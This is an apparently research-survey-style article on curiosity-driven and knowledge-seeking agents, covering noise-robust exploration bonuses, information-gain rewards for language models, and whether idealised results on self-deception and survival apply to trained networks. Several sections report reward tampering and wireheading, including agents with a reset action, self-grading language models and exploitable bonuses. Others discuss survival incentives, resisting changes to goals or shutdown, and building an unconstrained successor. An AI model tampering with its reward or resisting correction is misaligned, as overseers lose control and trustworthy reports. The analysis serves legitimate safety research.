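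The most recent design, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), discourages novelty itself. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$, and it hands control to a mentor whenever that value falls to −1 or below. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

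The safety theorem relies on a universal prior never ruling out a simple rule such as "the first time this happens, the reward becomes $-L$ forever". If a short program can recognise the event, this rule keeps enough weight to trigger the override. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event $E$ unless a mentor has done so first, provided that $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant. Each additional bit in $K(E)$ doubles the $L$ required.

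The agent also hands control to mentors at random, less and less often, and learns to match the best of them at almost all times. This decline can be slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the paper's theorem gives mentors control of about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

The handcuffs restrict good novelty as well as bad. If a cure required something no mentor had ever done, the agent might be unable to produce it. This agent is therefore close to the opposite of a knowledge-seeker, which looks for events that its hypotheses disagree about. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

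## Do curiosity bonuses in deep learning share the weakness for noise?

Engineers who train neural networks to explore cannot compute a universal mixture. They use a *curiosity bonus* instead, a reward that the learning system computes for itself. At each step, the system's total reward is

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t,$$

where $r^e$ is the reward from the environment, $r^i$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. Bonuses for prediction error share Shannon-KSA's weakness for noise. Bonuses for learning are closer to KL-KSA and mostly escape noise, though they often take a long time to do so and can fail for reasons that do not affect the ideal agent.

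A knowledge-seeking agent plans by predicting what it would learn from each action. A deep learning system trained with a curiosity bonus usually receives the bonus after it acts, and reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to the bonus more frequent. The system therefore returns to places where it used to learn something, even though the bonus there may be gone.

### Bonuses for surprise

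Schmidhuber's first curious learner, from 1991, earned a reward for prediction error. One network, the *world model*, predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the bonus is the size of its mistake. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the bonus as

$$r^i_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

where $\phi$ converts a screen image $x$ into a shorter list of numbers called features. This is Shannon-KSA's score with one trained network in place of the mixture. They point out that if the environment is random, even a perfect model still earns the entropy of the transition on average.

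In practice they assume that errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, which turns the formula into a squared error. This differs from Shannon-KSA's reward because squared error measures how far the outcome was from the prediction, not how improbable the outcome was. Suppose one fair coin decides whether a screen of 84 by 84 pixels turns black or white, and another decides the colour of a single pixel. Shannon-KSA gets 1 bit from each toss, but the squared error, measured on raw pixels, is 7,056 times as large for the first coin.

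*Inverse-dynamics features* can filter out some of the noise. They come from a network trained to infer which action the agent took between two observations, so they tend to leave out anything the agent cannot affect. They still include noise that the agent can switch on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting the future altogether. They give one network, $f$, random weights that never change, and train a second network, $\hat f$, to copy its output on every observation the agent meets. The bonus is the copying error,

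$$r^i_t = \big\|\hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Random network distillation (RND) works like a rough count of visits, because its prediction error is small for observations that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones. The target network $f$ always gives the same output for the same input, so the prediction problem contains no randomness.

No ideal agent behaves quite like RND. Shannon-KSA would toss a coin forever, but an RND agent soon stops getting a bonus from a coin that brings up one of two pictures. Static never shows the same picture twice, so whether its bonus fades depends on how well $\hat f$ generalises from old patterns to new ones. $\hat f$ can also generalise too well. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as serious drawbacks that the bonus disappears over time as the second network adapts, and that the method needs a well-initialised random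 network. Counting visits doesn't solve the noise problem either. Viteri and colleagues show that, on the alarm machine, an agent with a count-based bonus skips the informative inspection whenever it plans for at least 64 steps.

### Bonuses for learning

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) is the most direct attempt to give a neural network KL-KSA's goal. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, use a world model in which each weight has a mean and a spread instead of a single value. These bell curves, written $q(\theta)$, are the network's beliefs about its own weights $\theta$, and the bonus measures how far an observation moves them:

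$$r^i_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{t+1}(\theta)\,\|\,q_t(\theta)\big).$$

"VIME: Variational Information Maximizing Exploration" tests its method on tasks that give a reward only for success, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal, and agents with a prediction-error bonus also did badly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases.

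VIME's bonus does not shrink the way KL-KSA's score does, because Houthooft and colleagues divide each bonus by a typical recent value. If the typical information gain falls from 0.01 bits to 0.0001, the typical bonus stays at about 1. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this has the same effect as a shrinking bonus, since the differences between gains also vanish once the network has learned everything. Unlike KL-KSA, however, an agent with such a bonus has no limit on the total it can collect.

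Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five world models with different starting weights and different random samples of the data. The bonus is the variance of their predictions,

$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big\|\hat x_k - \bar x\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat x_k$ is model $k$'s prediction of the next observation and $\bar x$ is the average of the five predictions.

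KL-KSA's expected information gain is also the average divergence of the hypotheses from their mixture. If each model's prediction is the centre of a bell curve with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence between a model's curve and the curve around the average prediction is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. The expected information gain cannot exceed the average of these divergences.

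Five equally weighted models are a poor substitute for beliefs over all hypotheses, and their disagreement reflects only differences between their average predictions. Suppose a screen flickers either faintly or strongly around the same shade of grey, and both are equally likely. KL-KSA can learn 1 bit by finding out which, but all five models predict the same grey, so their disagreement is zero.

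A *learning-progress* bonus rewards the fall in prediction error. Houthooft and colleagues connect it to KL-KSA through Schmidhuber's idea of compression progress. If the network's beliefs are exact, the improvement in compression equals the KL divergence between old and new beliefs, with the two in the reverse order from VIME's.

An illustrative calculation shows how the bonuses respond to one pixel of static that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in every frame. The world models predict the average of the frames so far, and the information gain is calculated for a Bayesian learner that starts out not knowing the odds. The columns use different units, so only how fast they fall can be compared.

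| Frames seen | Prediction error | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00000001 |

The learning-progress column uses the error on new frames. Measuring the error on one frame before and after training on it is easier, but gives a different result. A network that moves its prediction 1% of the way towards each frame always predicts that frame better afterwards. Training on a frame of static reduces the squared error on that frame by about 2% every time, so the noise produces a small bonus forever.

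### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen noise cause trouble in their games, so in 2018 they built a test for it. In a 3D maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward only for reaching it. Without a bonus, agents never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, they typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features they tried, though some agents learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. Unlike Shannon-KSA, these agents had an outside reward to draw them away from the screen.

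*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (RND) describes an unintended noise trap. In its version of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus moved back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether a step at the boundary would take it across. Its average score was 400, against 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with RND. In *Private Eye*, the corresponding scores were 33, 105 and 8,666.

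Pathak and colleagues ran their disagreement bonus in a replica of the maze. It did about as well as prediction error when there was no television and better when there was one. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After training, prediction error still gave a larger bonus for the 1s, while the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both. In Atari games with randomly repeated actions, a version that needed less computation, because it estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network, did worse than five separate models.

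Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, attacked the noise term directly. Their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) has a world model that predicts each of the $D$ numbers in the next observation and also the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of each. The bonus subtracts the predicted noise from the error:

$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s_{t+1,j}-\hat s_{t+1,j})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\Big],$$

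where $\eta$ sets how much of the noise to subtract. The same kind of subtraction turns Shannon-KSA's expected score into KL-KSA's.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested AMA in grid worlds of four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise greatly reduced the number of states a prediction-error agent visited but hardly affected AMA. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next screen with random photographs. Without this action, RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than AMA, but both were vulnerable to it. They suggest RND remains vulnerable when a trap offers many new pictures.

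They also found a natural trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where leaving and re-entering a maze moves the banks to random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or where the banks would appear. This happened to earn a high score, since banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. With the noise subtracted, the car visited more of the maze but scored worse, so game score is an unreliable measure of exploration.

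AMA works only as well as its noise estimate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it subtracts the noise exactly, and that the estimate may become less reliable the further the agent explores from what it has already seen.

### Noise-robust bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Hou, An and Du (2025) still call exploration under noise an open problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a second network to predict how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is the predicted old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. LPM scores each observation before the world model trains on it, so it avoids the problem of measuring progress on a frame the model has just trained on.

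They prove that, if the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere, the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem only puts an upper limit on the gain, so a larger bonus need not mean that the agent learned more.

On the handwritten digits, LPM's bonus fell to zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 steps. AMA's bonus took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it differed between the two kinds. Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car in a valley, where an extra action froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the percentage of 100 regions that each agent visited, over five runs.

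| Bonus | No noise | With noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise (AMA) | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

The prediction-error bonus collapses under noise, as the theory predicts. LPM beats disagreement by six points in the noisy version, which is less than half the spread of LPM's own results, and trails it by 15 points without noise. AMA did badly even without noise. This may be because a network that can attribute its errors to noise gives too little reward for real ignorance.

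In a 3D maze with 2,176 states, LPM visited 1,348 on average across three conditions, about 95 more than the next best method. It visited more states with a wall of static (1,434) or an action that displayed random pictures (1,340) than with no noise (about 1,269), so differences of this size may be partly chance. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

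Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement in the world model's error over everything the agent has visited. If future steps count as much as present ones, the intermediate errors cancel. What remains for each visit is the error at the time minus the error that will be left when training ends. They train a small network, the critic, to estimate that final error $c(s,a)$, so the bonus is

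$$r^i_t = e_t(s,a) - c(s,a).$$

Setting $c$ to zero gives Schmidhuber's prediction-error bonus, and setting it to the error after one update gives his one-step learning progress. The critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what happens, so they expected it to settle well before the world model, and in their experiments it did. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, the method trained a world model faster and to higher accuracy than prediction error, visit counts or RND did. They did not compare it with ensembles because ensembles need several world models.

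*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) instead bases its bonus on features that a network learns by comparing moments in time. Its agent visited every state of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. Several methods can therefore keep exploring despite a noisy television, though researchers deliberately added the noise in nearly all of these tests.

### How a network can misjudge what it has learned

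KL-KSA ignores noise because it updates its beliefs exactly, considers hypotheses in which outcomes are random, and forgets nothing. A neural network may have none of these properties.

VIME approximates its beliefs by giving each weight an independent bell curve. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights almost exactly but say little about either one, so that their correlation is −0.99. The best independent curves, by the criterion that VIME uses, are then about seven times too narrow. A measurement of one weight whose noise has a tenth of the weight's true variance should provide 1.7 bits of information, but VIME would calculate only 0.13 bits. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced the independent curves with a better approximation and kept the rest of the learning algorithm, and the agents explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks.

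The model class may also leave out the true noise. KL-KSA has the same problem if it has only deterministic hypotheses. Suppose a network assumes that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the static on a screen has a standard deviation of 1. After $n$ frames, each new frame shifts the network's beliefs about the average brightness by about $72/n$ bits, compared with $0.72/n$ under the correct assumption. Its bonus after 1,000 frames is therefore as large as a correct network's bonus after 10. An ideal agent with the same wrong assumption would expect only faint static and would not plan around these gains. A trained system would return to the static because it learns from the bonuses it actually receives.

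A network can also be too small to learn what it is trained to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' movement isn't random, but it is so hard to predict that a prediction-error bonus could keep the robot playing with them. Bhaskara and Wang's critic subtracts any error that this particular network will never remove, so it treats the keys as noise. This uses a small network efficiently, but the agent may also ignore things that a larger network could learn.

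Finally, an agent can earn a bonus for relearning what its network has forgotten. VIME's world model trains on a pool that usually holds only the latest 100,000 steps, so a room the agent last visited 200,000 steps ago is no longer in the data. If the network has forgotten the room, the agent earns a bonus again when it returns. An agent scored on the fall in its uncertainty would gain nothing overall from forgetting and relearning, but VIME's bonus is never negative, so its agent isn't penalized for forgetting.

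Bhaskara and Wang make a related criticism of Schmidhuber's two bonuses, which depend only on the current step and so give the agent no reason to preserve what the model has already learned. But their own bonus would also reward relearning, because the error on a forgotten transition is high again while the critic's estimate of its final error is still low.

### Rewarding language models for informative searches

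Researchers have begun to use information gain to train language models that look things up. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train a system, InfoReasoner, to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward for each search depends on how much the retrieved text changes the model's beliefs about the answer.

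To estimate those beliefs, they sample 12 answers from the model without the retrieved text and 12 with it. A second model checks whether the answers in each pair imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" land in the same group. Each group's probability is the sum of the probabilities the language model gives to its answers. The entropy of these group probabilities is the *semantic entropy*, and the information gain is how much it falls after a search.

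This measure rewards confidence even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is asked where the band Buzzcocks formed and gives equal probability to Bolton, Manchester, London and Leeds. It then reads a misleading page and shifts to 97% for Manchester and 1% for each of the others. Semantic entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24, so the reward for the search is 1.76 bits, even though Hu and colleagues' page gives the correct answer as Bolton.

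They therefore train with a different reward, the change in the log probability of the correct answer $c^*$:

$$r_t = \log p(c^* \mid \text{with the text}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{without it}).$$

The misleading page now earns −4.6 bits. The total reward is the average search reward multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that do better than the rest.

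Hu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of questions and tested them on seven. The smaller model answered 34.6% correctly on average, compared with 30.1% for the best rival of its size. The larger one answered 39.1%, compared with 36.9%. On a benchmark of long web searches, the smaller model's success rate rose from 26.5% to 30.0%. On one of the seven sets, the smaller model scored only 14.4%, while a rival scored 32.0%.

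The smaller model averaged 29.9% with $\lambda = 0$ and 34.6% with the best weight, 0.6. Results were uneven around that weight, with 31.5% at 0.4, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1. Every positive weight did better than zero, so the search reward probably helps, but some of the 4.7-point gain at 0.6 may be luck.

Noise should not trap a system like InfoReasoner. A page of random characters is extremely improbable, so Shannon-KSA would seek it out, but the page would give InfoReasoner's model no evidence for one answer over another. InfoReasoner avoids the trap because its reward concerns a single question and its correct answer, both supplied by someone else, so it depends on the kind of teacher that Orseau wanted to remove.

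*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, sets a stricter standard for computational curiosity, with four features: a predictor of the environment that can learn, updates to that predictor from current interaction, a reward for the system's improvement, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. InfoReasoner chooses its searches in relation to a reward, but the reward measures how a document in the prompt changes an answer, and no part of the system has to get better at predicting its environment.

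## Do the results on self-deception and survival apply to trained systems?

Ring and Orseau concluded from their thought experiments that a knowledge-seeker "may be best suited to implement an Artificial General Intelligence", because it has no use for the delusion box and protects itself only to learn. Their arguments describe an agent that scores plans by its own beliefs, pursues that score by definition, lives one uninterrupted life and runs outside the world it studies. A neural network trained on a curiosity bonus differs on all four points, so it may not inherit both traits. The differences do not all affect its behavior in the same direction.

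### When the score comes from a program

The ideal knowledge-seeker stays out of the delusion box because it judges each plan by how the plan would change its own beliefs. A network trained with a curiosity bonus gets its score from a separate program, which reads stored data, such as the weights of a world model or a list of places visited, and returns a number. Training reinforces behavior that earns a high number, whether or not the network learned anything.

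This opens a route to self-deception that the delusion-box argument doesn't cover. That argument concerns altered observations, which cannot add information, and not actions that alter the stored data or the program that computes the bonus. Suppose the program keeps a table of beliefs that starts with 20 bits of entropy, and gives a bonus whenever the entropy falls. An honest learner needs a long series of experiments to collect the bonus for all 20 bits, but an agent that can overwrite the table can collect it in one step by giving any one hypothesis a probability of 1. KL-KSA would see no value in doing this, because it judges the action by its present beliefs and would learn nothing from writing a false certainty into a file.

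An agent can also collect extra reward if someone clears its record too often. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) describes an agent that earns a reward whenever it triggers parts of a program's code for the first time. Its designers keep the record of visited code when the browser returns to the start page, because otherwise the agent could cycle through a few states and be rewarded each time. The ideal theory does not need this safeguard, since nothing can erase the agent's history.

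The result on self-deception is therefore much weaker for trained systems, since it holds only to the extent that engineers prevent the agent from affecting the data and code that produce the bonus. But the survival incentive may become stronger. Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeker does not become a survival agent because it has no limitless source of utility. A bonus that the agent can set to its maximum at every step is such a source, and an agent that planned for it would have the same reason as a reward-seeker with a delusion box to guard its code.

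### What agents did when they could tamper

Few researchers have tested this with curiosity rewards, and the closest experiments do not use pure information gain. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small networks in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, the agent earned a bonus for relieving three artificial needs, each of which started at 0.5 and grew slowly. A view that the agent had not yet seen in that episode lowered the first need, picking up an object lowered the second, and opening or closing a door lowered the third. With $h_k$ for the level of need $k$, the bonus was

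$$r^i_t = D_t - D_{t+1}, \qquad D = \sum_k h_k^2.$$

Only the first need concerns novelty. But the bonus is structured like information gain, since it rewards a decrease in a stored quantity. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the total bonus in an episode cannot exceed the starting level of $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Metoyer wanted to know whether such a cap protects a bonus from exploitation.

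Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Of 80 training runs with this action, 2 learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs learned with the action and 20 of 20 learned without it. A bonus the agent could tamper with was also worse than no bonus. In one setting of the first task, 11 of 20 runs learned from the goal reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 with the bonus and the reset action.

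These agents were not maximising their reward. Metoyer calculated that on each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then solved the task would earn at least 1.46, whereas the trained agents earned about 0.7. Their choices stayed close to random. An agent choosing at random would press the reset on 14% of steps, while the trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10% where the needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27% where they grew faster. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper.

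A likely reason is that the reset removes the small rewards that lead the agent towards the goal, though the experiment did not isolate this effect. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25 at the start of an episode, but only about 0.004 ten steps after a reset, with needs growing by 1/160 per step.

Penalizing the agent for each press made it return to the task. The table shows the results of 20 runs at each penalty, with the slower growth rate.

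| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

A designer can use this remedy only if they already know which action is the tampering one. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a follow-up from the same year, Metoyer tested whether a bonus chosen by automatic search would be more robust. The search took 1,560 training runs and chose a bonus for new views, pick-ups, drops and door movements. All 20 test runs learned the key-and-door task with this bonus, but only 4 of 20 did when Metoyer added a free reset action. The success rate averaged over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 of agents that had only the goal reward. The search had never included a reset, so it did not select against bonuses that a reset would ruin.

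Language models show the problem more starkly, though without a curiosity reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models graded their own answers and received the grade as their reward. The reward soon rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed low. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summarisation and about 0.20 on judging sentiment. When models graded themselves but were rewarded for correct answers, their reward stayed close to their accuracy.

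Engineers who reward language models for novelty expect something similar. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can inflate some novelty scores by producing incoherent text. *CDE* (2025) caps the curiosity bonus relative to the ordinary reward for this reason, and *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct. These precautions don't show how often models would inflate their scores without them.

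The nearest thing to an information-gain reward that a network could game is in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, by Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026). They trained language models to play Twenty Questions, and rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gave to the secret word. They did not penalize falls in this probability. The 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won 33.7% of its games, compared with 24.4% for a model rewarded only for the outcome.

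In theory, the agent could exploit this reward. The reward doesn't penalize drops in the probability the model gives the right word, so the intermediate values no longer cancel. A model whose probability went from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again would be rewarded twice for one discovery. In practice, the models asked fewer questions and repeated themselves less as training went on. The limit of 20 turns, the penalty for redundancy and the low weight of 0.1 on the bonus may all have helped prevent the exploit. Training collapsed at weights of 0.5 or more.

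### Does a trained system want its bonus?

An ideal knowledge-seeker wants knowledge by definition, but a trained network has whatever goals training produced, and researchers disagree about whether those include a desire for the reward.

Some argue that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. During training, a reward strengthens whichever internal processes led to it. A network rewarded for entering unfamiliar rooms may develop a strong tendency to open doors without pursuing the bonus. It might even predict that editing the bonus program would produce an enormous bonus and still not edit it, much as a person can refuse a drug they believe would feel wonderful because they fear what it would do to them.

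Others reply that this underestimates a capable agent that keeps learning. Such an agent has to infer from its reward what counts as success. "I am rewarded for exploring" and "I am rewarded when this program returns a high number" both fit everything it has seen so far, and an agent that is good at generating hypotheses will think of both. If it keeps refining its idea of success to match the reward it receives, we can predict that it will interfere with the reward, whatever its deeper motive. The argument applies to capable agents that plan far ahead in unfamiliar situations, and it has little force for a small network in a grid world.

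The two sides agree more about tampering than about motives. An agent that cared only about opening doors might still want control of its training process, to stop further training from changing what it cares about. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, resists changes to its utility function for the same reason, which does not depend on the agent being curious.

Some of Metoyer's agents had no reset action, and their behaviour supports the first view, at least for simple networks. When the needs grew by 1/20 per step, nearly all of ten agents learned to pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again until time ran out. This was a bad way of getting the bonus, even though it looks like greed for it. Picking up the key relieved one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Metoyer found that these agents earned an average of −0.94 on 200 layouts, although every layout had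 a path to the goal worth at least 0.97. The agents had acquired a habit that did not maximise the reward. The self-grading language models did raise their reward, but a learned habit of writing high grades would look the same as a desire for high grades.

The bonus also tends to disappear after training. If engineers freeze the network's weights and switch off the program that computes the bonus, the network has no bonus left to tamper with. Whether it keeps exploring then depends on what it learned.

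The idealised results on self-deception and survival are irrelevant to a network that has acquired only habits, and we can predict its behaviour by asking what its training rewarded. The results become relevant if a network plans for its bonus, but then the weakness of a bonus that a program computes is relevant too.

### Short lives, resets and fading bonuses

The ideal agent is cautious because permanent shutdown would prevent it from learning anything more. In training, an agent that "dies" usually starts again a moment later, and how much it loses depends on whether its curiosity bonus is counted past the end of the episode. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which reimplements several curiosity bonuses, counts the bonus only up to the end of an episode, while the original version of random network distillation counted it across episodes.

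Suppose a jump earns a bonus of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the episode, and the agent expects a further bonus of 5 if it survives. If the agent counts bonuses only within the episode, the jump reduces its expected future bonus by 2.5, more than the 2 it earns, so the agent should not jump. If counting continues into the next episode and the agent needs 20 steps to get back to where it was, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the remaining bonus by only 18%, or 0.91. The expected loss is then about 0.45, so the agent should jump.

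No training example contains permanent shutdown, because once someone stops the run for good, no reward arrives and the network's weights never change again. The universal agents that Martin and colleagues studied are in the same position, since they never observe their own death. A network can learn from experience to avoid losing a game, but any tendency to resist being switched off would have to come from generalising that lesson or from explicit reasoning about what shutdown would prevent.

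Resets also change how long curiosity lasts. In Metoyer's grid worlds, the agent's needs and its record of views reset every episode, so it has as much reason to survive to the end of its thousandth episode as its first, and no reason to care what happens after that. An agent whose novelty record never resets, like the one that explored code through a browser, is closer to KL-KSA, since its reason to stay alive weakens as it runs out of new things to find.

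Designers often make the bonus fade as well. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a persistent bonus may bias the trained system away from the best solution to its real task. For example, in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), an agent earns a bonus for information gain over a series of matches, and the weight on the bonus falls linearly from the first match to the last.

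A fading bonus makes an agent less cautious, but only if the agent knows the bonus will fade. Suppose there are five matches, the weight falls in equal steps from 1 to 0, and the agent expects to learn one bit in each of the last four. Without fading, those bits are worth 4, so for one extra bit in the first match the agent would accept up to a 25% risk of being knocked out of the series. With fading, they are worth 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5, and it would accept a risk of up to 67%.

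All of this weakens the case that a curious system will protect itself. It does little to prevent tampering, since the reset action still ruined learning even though Metoyer's bonus was capped and restarted in every episode. A system that ran for a long time without resets and kept learning from a bonus that did not fade would have a survival incentive much closer to the ideal agent's.

### An agent inside the world it studies

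Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen, and he can hold every game he might be playing in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no clean boundary for inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can change herself, and is made of the same material as everything around her. AIXI and universal knowledge-seekers are like Alexei, whereas any system that engineers build will be like Emmy.

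The bound on KL-KSA's forecasting errors divides by the agent's belief in the true environment. An agent too small to store a true model of the world gives that model a belief of zero, so the bound no longer limits its errors. An agent can also lack a true model for reasons other than size. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

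An agent that reasons about itself can also compare plans incorrectly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take 5 dollars or 10 and first searches for proofs of what each choice would bring. It may prove the statement "if I take the 10, I get nothing" and so take the 5. The statement is then true, because the agent never takes the 10 and anything follows from a false premise. With enough time to search, their agent always finds this proof. A knowledge-seeker built this way could reject an informative experiment because it had proved that it would not run it.

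Defenders of the framework have answered part of the objection. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent of the traditional kind can still predict that a falling anvil will "kill" it, meaning that it would receive no more observations or rewards, provided its sensors and limbs count as part of the environment. This works as long as the equivalent of its skull is unbreakable and nothing such as heat or a magnetic field affects how it computes. Orseau did not think designers could count on that, because he expected future AI systems to face a gigantic number of attempts to modify them.

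In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025), an AIXI enthusiast, grants that AIXI cannot naturally reason about the environment changing its source code, and that its theory does not directly address limited computing power. Critics also cite the Heating Up game, in which a box of prizes destroys itself if it detects too much heat from the agent's processor. They argue that AIXI cannot see the danger because it does not know that a machine is doing its thinking. Wyeth answers that an approximation of AIXI that controls what its hardware computes would learn the connection between its computation and heat like any other regularity.

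In his harder example, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly. A knowledge-seeker without a model of its own program would make the same mistake. If it could learn 3 bits of information in a contaminated room and 20 elsewhere, and entering the room had an even chance of ruining the agent, it would lose 10 bits on average by entering. It would still go in, because it counts only the 3 bits it would gain.

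Wyeth's remedy is an agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations and plans one step at a time. It relies on a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which lets an agent reason about agents as powerful as itself. Such an agent can learn that radiation makes it misbehave, but it may also distrust itself without reason. For example, an agent that swims well might refuse to cross to a better island because it is not certain that it would keep swimming once in the water. Wyeth offered a theorem that the agent does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but has since marked it as broken.

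Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a simpler remedy, which applies Solomonoff's prediction method to actions and observations as a single sequence. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, this predictor never fully learns an environment that repeats each action back. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn deterministic environments. They don't know whether an agent using this predictor would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

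The survival incentive may be stronger for an embedded agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a pattern that its environment computes, as in Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn a grid of cells on and off. The world is always larger than such an agent. The agent's goal is "interactivity", which rewards behaviour that grows more complex but remains predictable from the agent's past, and an agent that stops learning does worse by this measure. An agent with this goal always has a reason to stay alive, while KL-KSA with a finite class of hypotheses eventually has none. It is unclear whether a network can sustain interactivity, since deep nonlinear networks struggled to do so in the paper's experiments, while deep linear ones did better as they grew.

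These agents keep learning partly by changing their own behaviour, which gives them something new to predict. This weakens Orseau's explanation of why knowledge cannot be faked, because an agent smaller than its world may not know in advance what it will do.

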